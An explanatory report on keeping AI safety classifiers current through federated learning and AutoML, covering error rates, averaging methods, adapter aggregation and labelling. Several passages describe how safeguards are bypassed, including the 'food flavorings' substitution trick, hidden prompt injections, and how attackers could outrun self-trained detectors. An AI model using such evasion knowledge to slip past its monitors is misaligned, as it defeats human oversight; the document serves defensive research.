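# Federated learning and automated machine learning for updating AI safety classifiers across many deployments

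## What safety classifiers do and why their training data is scattered

Safety classifiers, also called guard models or guardrails, are models that check the inputs and outputs of another AI system. One might label every request that users send to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Another might check the chatbot's answers, or the actions of an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks). Classifiers become outdated because people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests, so developers retrain them on fresh examples. The most useful examples are in the logs of many deployments (separately run uses of an AI system, each with its own users and data rules). Operators often aren't allowed to share those logs. Federated learning trains one shared model while the data stays with its owners, and automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses the model and its settings.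 Together they might keep a classifier current without anyone collecting the logs in one place.

### From a score to a block

A classifier's position determines what text it checks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes two common positions. An input guard checks the request and is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An output guard checks the answer and catches harmful content produced by an innocent-looking request. Some classifiers check both together. Anthropic moved to this design after testers got its Claude models to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of dangerous chemicals, a substitution that looked suspicious only when the answer was read alongside the request.

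A safety classifier usually outputs a number. Iris Content Guard, from the AI company Reflection (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), gives each request or answer 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in Reflection's policy. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the classifier flags an item x when its score s(x) is at least τ. By default, Iris flags anything that scores at least 0.5 in any category. The operator also decides whether to block a flagged request, queue it for a human reviewer, or pass it to a stronger classifier. Anthropic passes it to a stronger classifier, so it can accept more false alarms from its first stage, which uses less compute.

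A team can change a classifier's threshold without retraining the model, but it needs data to choose the new threshold. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to use a labelled sample of their own conversations, because error rates in production may differ from those on a benchmark.

### Counting the mistakes

The false positive rate is the share of safe content that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe content that it misses. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) writes them as conditional probabilities, P(flag | safe) and P(pass | unsafe). The rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when unsafe content is rare. The table below takes an invented batch of 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, and applies the rates measured for Iris on requests.

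| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe requests | 79 | 21 |
| 9,900 safe requests | 495 | 9,405 |

The false negative rate is 21/100, or 21%, and the false positive rate is 495/9,900, or 5%. About six in seven of the 574 flags are false alarms, so a false positive rate that sounds low can still overload a review team or annoy many customers.

AUROC evaluates a classifier's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two safe examples score 0.1 and 0.4, and two unsafe ones score 0.3 and 0.9. The unsafe example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

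*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations, after developers update that model. It tracks the "operating point", the pair of error rates at the threshold in use, because AUROC can miss changes in those rates. If every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag more safe traffic. The paper counts a probe as damaged if its false positive rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls by at least half.

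A single headline score can also hide large differences between classifiers. Many benchmarks report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe items caught). In Reflection's tests, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost equalled Iris on requests, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris caught 78.6%. DeepSeek's verdict probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust its flagging threshold.

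Which mistake is worse depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools lean permissive, while clinical tools and child safety lean strict. Deployments that share a classifier may well need different thresholds.

### The models in use in 2026

Safety classifiers vary widely in size. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the smallest, FGLGuard, which monitors teams of agents. It has 0.5 million parameters, or about 2 megabytes at four bytes each. It sits on top of a ready-made text encoder that training leaves unchanged, and one check takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents classifiers of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. Iris is much larger, with 28.7 billion parameters, of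 which 3.2 billion are active for any one token, and it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. One version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has about 120 billion parameters.

Small classifiers can perform almost as well as much larger ones on some tests. In their developers' own tests, the two larger lightweight guards came close to WildGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the dataset that WildGuard's developers had assembled. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small models to copy the labels of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. One answered in about 24 milliseconds without a graphics processor. Another wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for its teacher, though the teachers did better on the cleanest test set. The technology company Quickium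 both built the small models and ran the comparison.

Most published figures have an interested party behind them. Reflection developed the benchmark on which Iris leads, as well as Iris. Artificial Analysis ran its comparison, on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among the contestants; it says it did the analysis independently. Anthropic measured its own system on a month of live traffic and reported that it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, at about 1% extra computing cost. (That system concentrates on a few very dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, so the figure is hard to compare with a general-purpose guard's.)

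*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a study funded by Microsoft, reported less favorable results for three guards made by other companies, which it tested on 13 public datasets. Granite Guardian 3.1, with 2 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 10% of safe inputs and missed 59% of unsafe ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 7% and missed 46%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 6% and missed 49%. Four of the datasets consist of instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs to hijack an agent. Detecting these is a different task from spotting a harmful question, which may partly explain the worse results. Even so, a guard that does well on its developer's benchmark can miss about half of the unsafe inputs in another test.

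### Why the classifier changes more often than the model it guards

A large model's safety training is stored in its weights, so changing it means retraining an expensive system. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason companies put a separate, compact classifier in front of the model. The paper's account comes from the security company Sangfor, whose classifier has 1.7 billion parameters. Sangfor has to update it when a familiar harm arrives in a new form, such as a request rewritten in classical Chinese, or when a new harm arrives in an ordinary form. For example, a bank noticed that the classifier had let through requests for help with gambling. Researchers have also measured how fast detectors get worse without updates, and the discussion of labels includes those figures.

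Updates can make safeguards stricter or looser. After a reported bypass of the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. It also retrained the model's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. These aims conflict, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

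Some guards need little retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) adapts mainly through edits to a written list of permitted and forbidden intents, and gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy from the prompt. This helps when the policy changes, but probably helps less when an attack disguises a request so well that the model no longer recognises it as forbidden.

Developers usually retrain a classifier centrally, by collecting logs, labelling them, training on them and releasing the new version. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored everything with the current classifier. It then chose some items for labelling at random, some because they had high scores, and some because they had scores near 0.5, where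 the classifier's predictions were least certain. Annotators labelled the items under detailed instructions, auditors checked a portion, and the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Choosing items this way, called active learning, found up to 22 times more unsafe examples.

OpenAI needed the extra yield because some harms are very rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, a deployment with 50,000 prompts a month would see about 20 involving self-harm and eight or nine involving hateful threats, far too few to train on alone.

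Sangfor's manual cycle followed the same general steps and took a few days to two weeks per threat, so the team could handle three or four threats a month. Since April 2026, an automated pipeline has cut the cycle to between 16 and 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. It closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months.

Public data is a poor substitute for logs. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were much longer. Specialist fields add their own vocabulary. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to account for risk, and hiding one can be fraud, but a general-purpose guard is likely to classify the request as safe.

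Synthetic data is a more plausible substitute for private logs. Choi and colleagues used a language model to generate their specialist examples from Wikipedia terms, so they needed no records from banks or hospitals. Sangfor's pipeline generates about 4,000 training examples per threat, but it starts from at least 30 real examples from customers, live traffic, security forums and the company's own testers. So private examples may matter less for their number than for showing that an attack exists.

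### Why the logs stay where they are

Contracts are the most direct obstacle. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer settings with zero data retention, zero operator access or restricted human review. Under these settings, a guard can classify an input as it passes, but no employee may look at the input afterwards to check whether the guard was right. Some arrangements also bar other models from processing the text.

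Prompts often contain personal data, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing such data and restricts its reuse for purposes incompatible with the original one. Agent logs are also commercially sensitive because they record tool outputs and proprietary workflows. Yu and colleagues point out that sending embeddings, the lists of numbers into which an encoder turns text, would not solve the problem, because others can reconstruct nearly the exact wording from them. Even a single company may keep data separate between its services, as Microsoft does.

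Zero retention also complicates federated learning, which still needs examples to be stored somewhere. A customer that keeps its own logs can train on them even if the platform keeps nothing, but if nobody keeps any data, there is no dataset to train on.

### A few organisations or millions of devices

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings, cross-silo and cross-device. In both, a client is a deployment or device that takes part in the training.

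| | A few organisations (cross-silo) | Many devices (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Almost always online | Only a fraction at any time |
| Participation | Can join every round and remember earlier ones | Usually once per training task |
| Identity | The server can address each client | The server cannot single one out |
| Reliability | Relatively high | 5% or more drop out of a round |
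| Main bottleneck | Computation or communication | Often communication |

Definitions of this kind of federated learning differ on how many organisations can take part. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds, while *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives a range of two to a hundred and assumes each stays for the whole training process.

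Banks, hospitals and software companies that run their own AI services fall in the first column. A guard that runs on people's phones falls in the second, where upload size matters. A phone can upload FGLGuard's 2 megabytes, but a full copy of Iris would be about 57 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The difference also affects trust and privacy. Twenty companies can sign a contract with one another and expel a member that sends bad updates, which is not possible when a server collects updates from millions of anonymous phones. But a company has less privacy than a phone user, because one contribution is easier to detect in an average of four than in an average of millions.

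### What each technique handles

In federated learning, clients keep their data and train a shared model by sending model updates to a coordinating server. The term dates from 2016, and Google's phone keyboard was an early large-scale use. Avent and colleagues also specify, as looser descriptions do not, that the updates should contain only what the learning task needs and that the server should combine them as early as possible. Federated learning replaces the collecting step in the cycle of collecting, labelling, training and releasing, and it changes how the training runs. Each client still has to find and label its own examples.

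AutoML searches for the models, training settings and thresholds that a person would otherwise choose. The settings include hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or model size, which developers fix before training starts. A basic search trains many candidates, scores each on data kept out of training, and keeps the best. Federated projects already do this by hand. In the workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers train several variants of a model and then select good candidates. AutoML automates that selection and can repeat it whenever new data arrives. However, it needs a reliable score for every candidate, and when the test examples are as scattered as the training examples, computing that score is also a federated problem.

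## How a round of federated training works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), the method on which most later ones build. It trains a model in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server chooses the clients for the round and sends each of them the current classifier.
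2. Each client trains its copy on its own labelled examples. It scores a small batch, measures how far the scores are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce that loss. It then moves on to the next batch, and may go through all its data several times.
3. Each client returns its new weights and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result is the classifier for the next round.

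The server repeats this until the classifier stops improving. The averaging step has a short formula:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here t is the current round, and wₜ₊₁ is the set of model weights with which the next round starts. Client k trains on nₖ examples and returns the weights wₖ. The total number of examples across the participating clients is n, and Σₖ is the sum over those clients. Each client therefore contributes to the average in proportion to its share of the data, nₖ / n.

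If each client took only one training step, using all its data, averaging their models would give the same result as one step on the pooled data. This is slow because every step needs a round of communication. McMahan and colleagues therefore let clients take many steps between averages. On a test with handwritten digits, this cut the number of rounds needed for 99% accuracy from 626 to 18 when every client had a random sample of the digits. When most clients had only two of the ten digits, the number fell from 483 to 173, a much smaller saving. Uneven data doesn't always hurt this much. In a test on Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, the number of rounds fell from 3,906 to 41.

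The clients also need to start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from different random starting points, and averaging their weights produced a model far worse than either. When both classifiers started from the same point, the averaged model was better than either.

### What averaging does to a rare attack

Suppose that three deployments train a shared classifier, and that their local training sets one of its weights to different values.

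| Deployment | Examples | Share of the average | Local value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Small | 500 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.30, so the shared classifier's value is close to the large deployment's. Equal shares would give (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.60.

Suppose that only the small deployment has seen a new attack, and that a high value of this weight helps to detect it. Its own copy may catch the attack, while the shared classifier, with the weight at 0.30, may miss it. If the other deployments' examples have little to do with this weight, their training will leave it roughly unchanged, and the small deployment can raise it a little more each round. If their examples favor a low value, for instance because the attack resembles their ordinary traffic, their training will lower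 it again.

Training on the pooled logs would also give the small deployment's examples 5% of the influence, so this isn't a flaw specific to federated learning. Like pooled training, weighting by size aims for the lowest average loss over all examples. That is sensible if future traffic will look like past traffic, but less so if the classifier is shared to help the large deployment catch attacks that haven't reached it yet.

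With equal shares, each example from the small deployment, including any that is mislabelled, would count 16 times as much as an example from the large one. An operator could also gain influence by splitting its data among several clients.

### Client drift

Data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when the mix of topics, attacks or labels differs from client to client. With such data, the many local steps that save communication cause client drift, which *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) analysed. Each client's training moves towards the weights that are best for its own data, and the average of those weights generally isn't the best set for all clients together.

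Suppose a bank and a hospital with equally many examples train a model with a single weight, w. The bank's loss is w², which is lowest at 0. The hospital's loss is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and rises much more steeply. Their average loss is lowest at w = 0.9. But if each trains until its own loss stops falling, they return 0 and 1, which the server averages to 0.5. Every later round starts from 0.5 and ends there again.

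A safety classifier can drift in a similar way. A deployment with no unsafe examples can lower its loss by scoring everything as safe, and the longer it trains, the further its copy moves in that direction. Taking fewer or smaller local steps limits the drift but requires more rounds of training. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift can slow FedAvg down even when every client joins every round and uses all its data at each step.

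FedProx, from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty for moving far from the model that the server sent. Client k no longer minimizes its ordinary loss Fₖ(w) but this sum:

hₖ(w) = Fₖ(w) + (μ / 2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

The term ‖w − wₜ‖² is the squared distance between the client's current weights w and the weights wₜ it received at the start of the round. The coefficient μ sets the strength of the penalty, and when μ = 0 the client's objective is the same as in FedAvg.

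For the bank and the hospital, the server would settle at about 0.64 with μ = 2 and at about 0.83 with μ = 18, which is much closer to the ideal 0.9. However, the stronger penalty slows training. Each round closes 70% of the remaining distance to the final value with μ = 2, but only 30% with μ = 18.

FedProx adds almost no computation and no traffic, so the main extra work is finding a good μ. Li and colleagues tried four values on each of five datasets. The best was 1 on three datasets, 0.01 on another and 0.001 on the last. They also tested a simple rule that raises μ when the loss rises and lowers it after the loss has fallen for five rounds in a row, and it worked well on two synthetic datasets. Yu and colleagues used μ = 0.01 for FGLGuard, the small classifier for teams of agents.

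The best-known result for FedProx is an average gain of 22 percentage points in test accuracy over FedAvg, but this probably overstates the effect of the penalty. The result comes from simulations in which 90% of the devices chosen in each round were too slow to finish training. FedAvg discarded their partial work and FedProx used it, so some of the gain came from the extra work. Karimireddy and colleagues also found no theoretical advantage for FedProx over FedAvg in the case they compared, in which the clients' best weights were very similar.

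SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each training step. Each client keeps an estimate of the direction in which its own data moves the model, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. At every step, the client subtracts its own estimate and adds the average. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that an ideal correction would make all clients converge on the same weights. The client and server must each send a second set of numbers as large as the model, which doubles the traffic. Clients also have to store their estimates between rounds. A bank that joins every round can do that, but a phone that takes part once has no later round in which to use its estimate.

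### Giving each domain an equal share

FedProx and SCAFFOLD change how clients train, but leave the small deployment with 5% of the average. Yu and colleagues change the shares themselves. They group clients into domains, such as banking or health care, and give every domain the same total. Within a domain, shares still depend on size:

αₖ = (1 / D) × (nₖ / S)

Here αₖ is client k's share, D is the number of domains, nₖ is the size of client k's dataset, and S is the total size of all the datasets in client k's domain. If the large and medium deployments in the earlier example are banks and the small one is a hospital, their shares become 42%, 8% and 50%. The shared weight rises from 0.30 to 0.63. An operator can't increase its total share by splitting its data among several clients in the same domain, as it could if every client had an equal share. With only one domain, this scheme is the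 same as FedAvg.

The largest domain pays for this. When Yu and colleagues switched from size weighting to domain weighting, AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.673 on the largest of their domains, and rose by 0.07 to 0.08 on two smaller ones. (The size weights probably counted recorded episodes. Yu and colleagues define size by the number of agents in the recordings, but each domain had the same number of those, which would have made the two schemes identical.)

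Domain weighting also requires someone to define the domains. If the hospital counted as its own domain only because banking was defined broadly, it would still get half the weight in the average. A domain with 500 examples and half the weight can also pass on its quirks and errors to everyone else, so it would make sense to set a minimum domain size or a maximum weight.

### Adapters for large guard models

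A client can easily retrain and send all of FGLGuard's 0.5 million weights. For a guard with billions of parameters, clients usually train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves each of the model's large weight matrices, W₀, unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. In federated training, every client already has W₀, so the clients and the server send each other only the adapters.

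If the server combines adapters by averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying the two averages, it gets the wrong correction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the matrices are single numbers. The bank's training gives B = 1 and A = 3, and the hospital's gives B = 3 and A = 1. Both products are 3, so the combined correction should also be 3. But the averages of B and A are both 2, so the server's correction is 2 × 2 = 4.

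*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) traces the error to multiplying one client's B by another client's A. Multiplying the two averages gives a quarter of the sum of four products: the bank's B with the bank's A (3), the hospital's B with the hospital's A (3), and two mixed pairs (1 and 9). No client trained the mixed pairs together. With ten clients, 90 of the 100 products are mixed. The formula in *PreLort* (2026) shows that weighting clients by data size doesn't remove them: if the bank had 80% of the data, the server's correction would be 3.64. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) attributes the unreliability of separate averaging on non-IID data to the mixed products.

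This error matters more when the clients move further apart during a round. *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it comes only from the part of the product in which a change to B multiplies a change to A, so it is very small when both changes are small. The error can grow when clients take more local steps, and it grows when their data differs more. Both conditions also cause drift.

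The server could average the products BA directly, but the result would no longer fit into an adapter of the same size. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) point out in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* that the rank of this average can be as high as the clients' ranks added together, and that it could multiply again in every round. The table below includes three proposed ways around this: the "residual" method from Singhal and colleagues, the "refactor" method from *FedSVD* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), and the "complementary" method from Ma and colleagues.

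| Fix | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Clients train only B and all keep the same random A | The adapter can learn less |
| Alternate | Clients train B in one round and A in the next | Only one matrix improves in each round |
| Stack | The server joins all the clients' matrices into one larger adapter | The download grows with the number of clients |
| Residual | The server averages A and B separately, then adds the missing difference to W₀ | The download grows with the number of clients, and W₀ changes every round |
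| Refactor | Clients train only B, and the server splits the new product BA into a better-chosen pair | The server has to factorize a large matrix for every layer |
| Complementary | For each column of B and its matching row of A, clients train one and freeze the other | Half of the adapter stays fixed in each round |

The stack and residual methods also require the server to receive each client's matrices, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a protocol discussed later that gives the server only the sum of the updates.

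Two groups tested these fixes and ranked them differently. Singhal and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions divided at random among three clients. Separate averaging scored 83.6%, freezing A 77.4% and the residual method 86.0%, compared with 86.4% for training on pooled data. Lee and colleagues found almost the reverse on five language-understanding tests, where separate averaging scored 73.8%, freezing A 85.0%, the residual method 60.8% and their own refactor method 86.3%. Both groups ranked their own method first. They used different models and training schedules (Singhal and colleagues averaged only once in the Llama test), so the results don't directly contradict each other, but neither ranking reliably shows which fix would work best for a guard model.

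Separate averaging can also work well enough. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) used plain FedAvg to train adapters across five simulated institutions with non-IID data. On a financial-news sentiment test, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for pooled training and an average of 69.1% when each institution trained alone. The company Sherpa.ai ran this benchmark on its own platform, which it has an interest in promoting. Still, the result suggests trying separate averaging first, with few local steps. Using data they are free to pool, developers can compare the shared guard with one trained on pooled data, and adopt a fix if the shared guard performs much worse.

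### How much data has to travel

The traffic in one round is twice the number of clients times the size of an update, because every client downloads the model or adapter and uploads a new version. The table shows this traffic for FGLGuard and for Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the guard Qwen3Guard. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues calculated the adapter figures from the size of the updates. The FGLGuard row uses the file size given earlier, and the last row assumes two bytes per parameter.

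| What the clients send | Clients | One upload | All traffic in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FGLGuard (0.5 million parameters) | 4 | 2 MB | 16 MB |
| Rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B | 5 | about 150 MB | 1.5 GB |
| IA3 adapter for Qwen3-8B | 5 | about 2 MB | 18 MB |
| All of Qwen3-8B | 5 | about 16 GB | about 160 GB |

FGLGuard's full 40-round training run would therefore move about 640 MB, or 160 MB per client. The four-round LoRA run would move about 6 GB. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones could upload at most 1 MB a second. At that speed, uploading FGLGuard would take two seconds, the LoRA adapter about two and a half minutes, and all of Qwen3-8B more than four hours.

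IA3 is a smaller adapter that learns only how much to amplify or dampen some of the model's internal signals. It has no pair of matrices to multiply, so the problem with separate averaging doesn't arise. But it was less accurate on the financial test, scoring 80.9% to LoRA's 86.3%. Among the LoRA fixes, the stack and residual methods can cancel most of the savings. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, they required 52 million numbers, compared with 0.8 million for separate averaging and 0.4 million for freezing A.

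Uploads of 150 MB each are unlikely to be a serious obstacle for organisations with ordinary business connections, but hardware may well be. Although LoRA trains few parameters, each client still has to run the whole model, which took about 29 GB of graphics memory for Qwen3-8B. QLoRA, a variant that stores the unchanged weights at lower precision, reduced this to about 21 GB with the same traffic and the same accuracy on the financial test. A deployment that rents its AI service and has no graphics processors of its own could train FGLGuard on an ordinary processor, but would have to buy or rent hardware to help train a guard of this size.

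## Where the labels come from inside each deployment

Each deployment has to label its own examples as safe or unsafe, and no central team can read the logs to check the labels. An update trained on bad labels may look much like any other update. A deployment can get labels from its own moderators, user reports, an AI judge (a general-purpose language model prompted to apply the safety policy) or the classifier's own predictions.

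| Source | Cost per label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | High | Too slow for rare harms, and they disagree on unclear cases |
| User reports | Almost nothing | Few people report an attack that they carried out themselves |
| AI judge | Low | Weaker on disguised requests and specialist advice |
| Classifier's own predictions | Almost nothing | Labels new kinds of attack as safe |

### Moderators and user reports

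A deployment's own moderators can often read text that outsiders aren't allowed to see, but they would find very few examples of rare harms by reading at random. Like OpenAI's annotators, they need to use the current classifier to select most of the text they review.

Raters also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's request was harmful. Some had to fill gaps in the policy, such as whether a chatbot may simply change the subject after a harmful remark. Others may have had different views of what is harmful. Clearer instructions can fix the misunderstandings and a more specific policy can fill the gaps, but neither settles a difference in values. In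 a federated project, nobody can compare disputed examples across deployments. Raters at each deployment could instead label the same small public set, and the project could compare their answers.

User reports are most useful for false positives, because people complain when a classifier blocks a harmless request. Someone who has just jailbroken a chatbot has little reason to report it. (A hijacked agent is different, since the user is the victim and may report the attack after noticing it.)

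Labels from the public also need checking. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues could use only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks in an earlier dataset, which came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Many of the others were role-play stories written to get one particular kind of answer, but the researchers needed templates that work with any harmful request.

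### AI judges

The Qwen Team labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data by having several general-purpose models vote (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The resulting labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a single AI judge agreed with human hate-speech labels on 86.4% of one set of texts and 87.6% of a newer set.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. They were generally poor at spotting the unsafe advice, which makes them poorly suited to labeling a bank's data.

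Disguised requests are another weak point for AI judges. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guards, and agreed with the original label on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to hide their intent (18.7%) than among plain ones (7.0%). The paper attributes this gap to disguises fooling automated labellers more than they fool people. If so, AI judges are less reliable on disguised prompts, which are the examples a classifier update most needs.

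If a contract bars outside models from processing the text, the judge also has to run inside the deployment, which may mean using a smaller and less accurate model.

### Self-training on slowly changing attacks

In self-training, a classifier labels new examples and then trains on those labels. Piet and colleagues tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter detector on human-labelled prompts from the first month. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on all the data so far, treating its labels as correct.

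The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each detector missed.

| Detector | At a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.1%, last month only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | Not reported |

The fixed detector missed only 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but its false negative rate rose by more than five percentage points in nine months. Self-training prevented this rise and worked as well as retraining on correct labels for every prompt. The often-quoted fall from 4% to 0.3% compares the fixed detector with the self-trained one over the whole test period. The first figure, 4.2% before rounding, has a margin of error of two percentage points over ten training runs.

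Self-training works when each new attack resembles an older one. Suppose early jailbreaks contain phrases A and B, the next ones B and C, and the latest C and D. A detector trained only on the early ones recognises B but never learns C, so it misses the latest attacks. A self-trained detector catches the second group because of B, learns C from it, and can then catch the latest group. But if attackers jump from A and B to D and E, the detector labels the new attacks as safe, and retraining on those labels reinforces the mistake.

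Self-training also depends on having enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues started with only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 0.2% when it had correct labels throughout. When it started with the same week of labels and was retrained every two months, it did no better than a detector that was never retrained.

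Retraining on only the more uncertain half of each week's prompts raised the classifier's miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, at a 1% false positive rate. When a classifier supplies the labels, the ones it is least certain about are the most likely to be wrong. OpenAI also chose uncertain examples, but had people label them.

Smaller or partly frozen models gained much less from self-training, which matters for classifiers that clients can train with little compute. At a 1% false positive rate, self-training cut the share of jailbreaks missed by a model about a third of the size from 6.5% to 5.4%, while retraining on correct labels cut it to 0.3%. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of an unchanged 3-billion-parameter model, self-training raised the share missed from 3.6% to 4.4%. FGLGuard is also built on an unchanged encoder, so it might have a similar problem.

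### How far these results carry over

About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, far more than in ordinary traffic. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector correctly labels about 3,890 prompts in this dataset as jailbreaks and mislabels about 20 harmless ones. In a log of a million prompts with 100 jailbreaks, the same error rates would produce about 100 correct jailbreak labels and 1,000 wrong ones. A deployment with so few attacks would need people or a second model to check the flagged prompts before training on them.

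The attacks also repeat more than real ones might. Piet and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on one website, favoring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and inserted a different harmful request each time. They included only single-message, general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who does adapt could look for the sudden jump that self-training can't follow. The data is about three years old, so the 0.3% shows that the method can work, but not how often a detector would miss attacks in 2026.

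### Recognising new attacks by their effects

Piet and colleagues also built a second system, active monitoring, for attacks that look unfamiliar. It needs no labels and tests what a suspicious prompt does:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer, and only prompts with harmful answers go further.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt as a jailbreak.

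Using different kinds of harm helps rule out prompts that work only once. If the model ignores the inserted requests and keeps answering the original one, all ten answers contain the same kind of harm.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The self-trained detector did better on familiar attacks but much worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers and 79% of the GCG ones, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Most of the remaining misses occurred because the second step couldn't separate the template from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense.

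Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to alert analysts, since its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining. Their implementation also relied on two OpenAI services, so a deployment with private logs would need replacements it can run itself.

### When deployments disagree about what is unsafe

Two deployments with different policies can correctly give the same text opposite labels. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share marked unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which banned even images of couples embracing.

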